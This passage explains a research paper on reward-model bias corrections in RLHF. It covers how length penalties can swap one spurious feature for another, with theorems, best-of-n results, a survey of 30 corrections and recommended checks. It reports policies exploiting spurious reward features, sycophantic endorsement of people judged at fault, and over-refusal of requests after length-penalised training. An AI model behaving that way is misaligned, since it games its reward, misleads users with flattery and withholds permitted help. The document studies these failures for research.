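They add a separate category for corrections whose outcome depends on the answers used to build them. For example, a length correction might work when built from human ratings but overcorrect when built from an AI judge's ratings.

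Their length penalty experiment counts as harmful substitution because they use TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and treat confidence as spurious. But they didn't have people or an AI judge compare the policies' ordinary answers, so the shorter answers might have been better in ways that TriviaQA doesn't measure.

The definition also counts a change in either direction. At a correlation of +0.5, the correction in the example reduces confidence from 1 to 0.5. This would count as substitution if the true reward also fell, even though nothing would have replaced length in the ordinary sense.

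### Why scores on existing answers can miss the problem

According to the paper's main theorem, the same reward model and correction can lead to different outcomes even when every score on a fixed set of answers stays the same and the true reward of those answers is known.

A version of the proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. In the fixed set of test answers, the three features are uncorrelated. The starting models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their own answers. With β = 1, correcting the reward has these effects:

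| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test answers and their scores are identical in all four rows, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the rows. Adding more test answers or features doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues use a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. This table reverses the sign, so confidence rises, but the theorem still holds.

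The theorem requires test answers that don't come from the starting model. If the answers do come from that model and β is known, a developer can estimate the outcome by giving high-reward answers more weight. This estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Benchmark scores are still informative on average, despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the outcome of PPO. But these scores can't guarantee that a particular correction worked.

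Ranking accuracy also does not measure changes in scale. If a correction halves every score, the order of the answers stays the same, but the policy trains as if the KL penalty had doubled.

### What would tell the outcomes apart

A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing the true reward and the spurious features in their answers. This is close to a restatement of the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by those differences. It's still useful because it specifies what to measure. The result relies on several assumptions:

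- **The true reward is measurable.** In practice a developer has only a proxy, such as human ratings or accuracy on a test.
- **The list of spurious features is complete.** The policy could exploit a feature that nobody thought to measure.
- **Features can vary separately.** No feature in the list may duplicate others, and each must be able to change while the rest stay fixed. A count of exclamation marks strains this assumption, because a very short answer has no room for many.
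- **Training reaches the best policy for its reward and KL penalty.** A short or unstable run may stop well before that.
- **Rewards and features are bounded.** This is a technical condition that keeps the averages finite.

The proof of the first theorem uses normal distributions and linear rewards because they give exact answers. In a simulation with a squared length term in the reward, Lamparth and colleagues could still produce every outcome.

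The taxonomy uses only averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and too hesitant on the other half. It also classifies a partly useful feature, such as length, as relevant to the true reward, so it doesn't count a shift towards that feature as substitution.

### Two published corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing corrections for length. One, by Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from the reward model. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), fits a smooth curve to the relationship between length and score, then subtracts that curve from the score. That paper reports an average gain of 3.11 points on RewardBench across 33 reward models.

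The new test used best-of-n selection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each chose their favourite, with and without the correction. Across all AlpacaEval answers, the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and there the results were much worse:

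| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation within prompts, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected choices | GSM8K correlation within prompts, before and after | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17, 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30, 0.02 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06, −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03, 0.15 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13, −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02, 0.11 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
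| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07, −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01, 0.13 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09, −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02, 0.07 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

After the correction, the four newer models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K. Differences between prompts probably explain this. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the curve will subtract points for length, even when the reward model compares two answers to the same prompt. On GSM8K the relationship may run the other way, because hard problems tend to have long solutions and low scores.

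These results show that a correction can pass its own test and still fail when someone uses the reward to choose answers. They don't show bias substitution, because Lamparth and colleagues measured only length and the quality of the chosen answers. The AlpacaEval win rates are also all within two percentage points of 50%. The correction ran at its standard strength for every reward model, although its developers had found that a higher setting worked better on RewardBench.

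Removing the length direction did better, with win rates above 50% for every model except AllenAI's. Lamparth and Fein worked on both that method and this comparison, so a test by another group would be more convincing.

### Shorter answers and sycophancy

Length could be linked to sycophancy as well as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster at fault, and an AI judge marked whether each answer endorsed the poster's behaviour.

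Endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post, with a 95% interval of 108.9 to 140.0. If the same correlation holds in a policy's answers during training, a length penalty could make the policy more sycophantic. The length penalty experiment showed no clear sign of this, but it tested a different kind of sycophancy, in which the policy abandons correct answers under pressure.

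The link also depends on the measure. The models had separately given a one-word verdict on each post, and verdicts in the poster's favour were not reliably associated with the length of the full answer. The two measures agreed on 72% of answers. The abstract of *Reward Bias Substitution* on the ICML conference site describes a link that reverses when human and AI judges disagree. The full paper does not claim this about these data, and notes that neither measure is a human rating of the answers.

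### Thirty published corrections

None of the 30 works on correcting preference learning that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation. They fall into three groups:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward appeared to rise, but other spurious features weren't adequately measured | 12 |
| No separate measure of the correction's effect on true reward | 13 |

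Two of the five entries in the first row are there because of the best-of-n tests just described, not results in their original papers. ODIN, FiMi-RM and Crome are in the second row. The Crome paper does track length and refusals, but not confidence, and no surveyed work measured confidence in the answers of a trained or selected policy. ArmoRM is in the third row because its paper tests the reward model without training a policy on it.

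The survey shows a gap in the evidence, so most of these corrections may still work well. The standard is also demanding because it requires every other spurious feature to stay the same, within measurement error. A developer could reasonably accept a small rise in confidence for much better answers, but that result would count as contaminated success under the taxonomy.

### Independent evidence

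No one seems to have independently replicated the length penalty experiment or published a reply to the paper so far. The closest outside evidence is a LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, which describes reinforcement learning on math problems with Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B.

The trained models took more shortcuts. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, Qwen3-4B was right 94% of the time before training and 84% after training with a length penalty. In half of the wrong answers, it had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. But hallucinations didn't increase on a set of real conversations, and accuracy on competition mathematics held steady.

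This doesn't contradict Lamparth and colleagues, because the length penalty worked differently. It applied only to correct answers. At the strength used for the spelling test, a correct answer always earned at least 0.6 and a wrong one earned 0, so a policy could never gain by being brief and wrong. With Lamparth and colleagues' penalty, a short wrong answer can beat a long correct one if the reward model's scores are close enough. This suggests that penalising length only among correct answers may be safer, but the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and rewards.

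Other evidence is indirect. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which policies trained with PPO and a length penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too many requests. That work didn't measure whether the penalty caused the refusals. In image recognition, training a model not to use one misleading cue has made it rely more on another.

### Checks to run on a corrected reward

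Lamparth and colleagues recommend these checks before anyone claims that a correction has worked:

- **Test the policy's own answers.** Use both the original and the corrected reward for best-of-n selection or a short reinforcement learning run, then compare the quality of the resulting answers. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward.
- **Measure other features.** Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers.
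- **Compare answers to the same prompt.** A correlation across all prompts isn't enough.
- **Report the spread of scores.** Give the standard deviation before and after the correction, since a change in scale affects training even when the ranking stays the same.
- **Use at least two starting models.** They should come from different families, because the outcome can depend on the starting model.
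- **Build the correction from more than one source.** Human and AI ratings, for example, may lead to different corrections.
- **Try weaker corrections if quality falls.** If removing half of the dependence on length improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, length was probably carrying useful information.

For a reward trained on one HelpSteer2 attribute, the second check could also include ratings of the other four.
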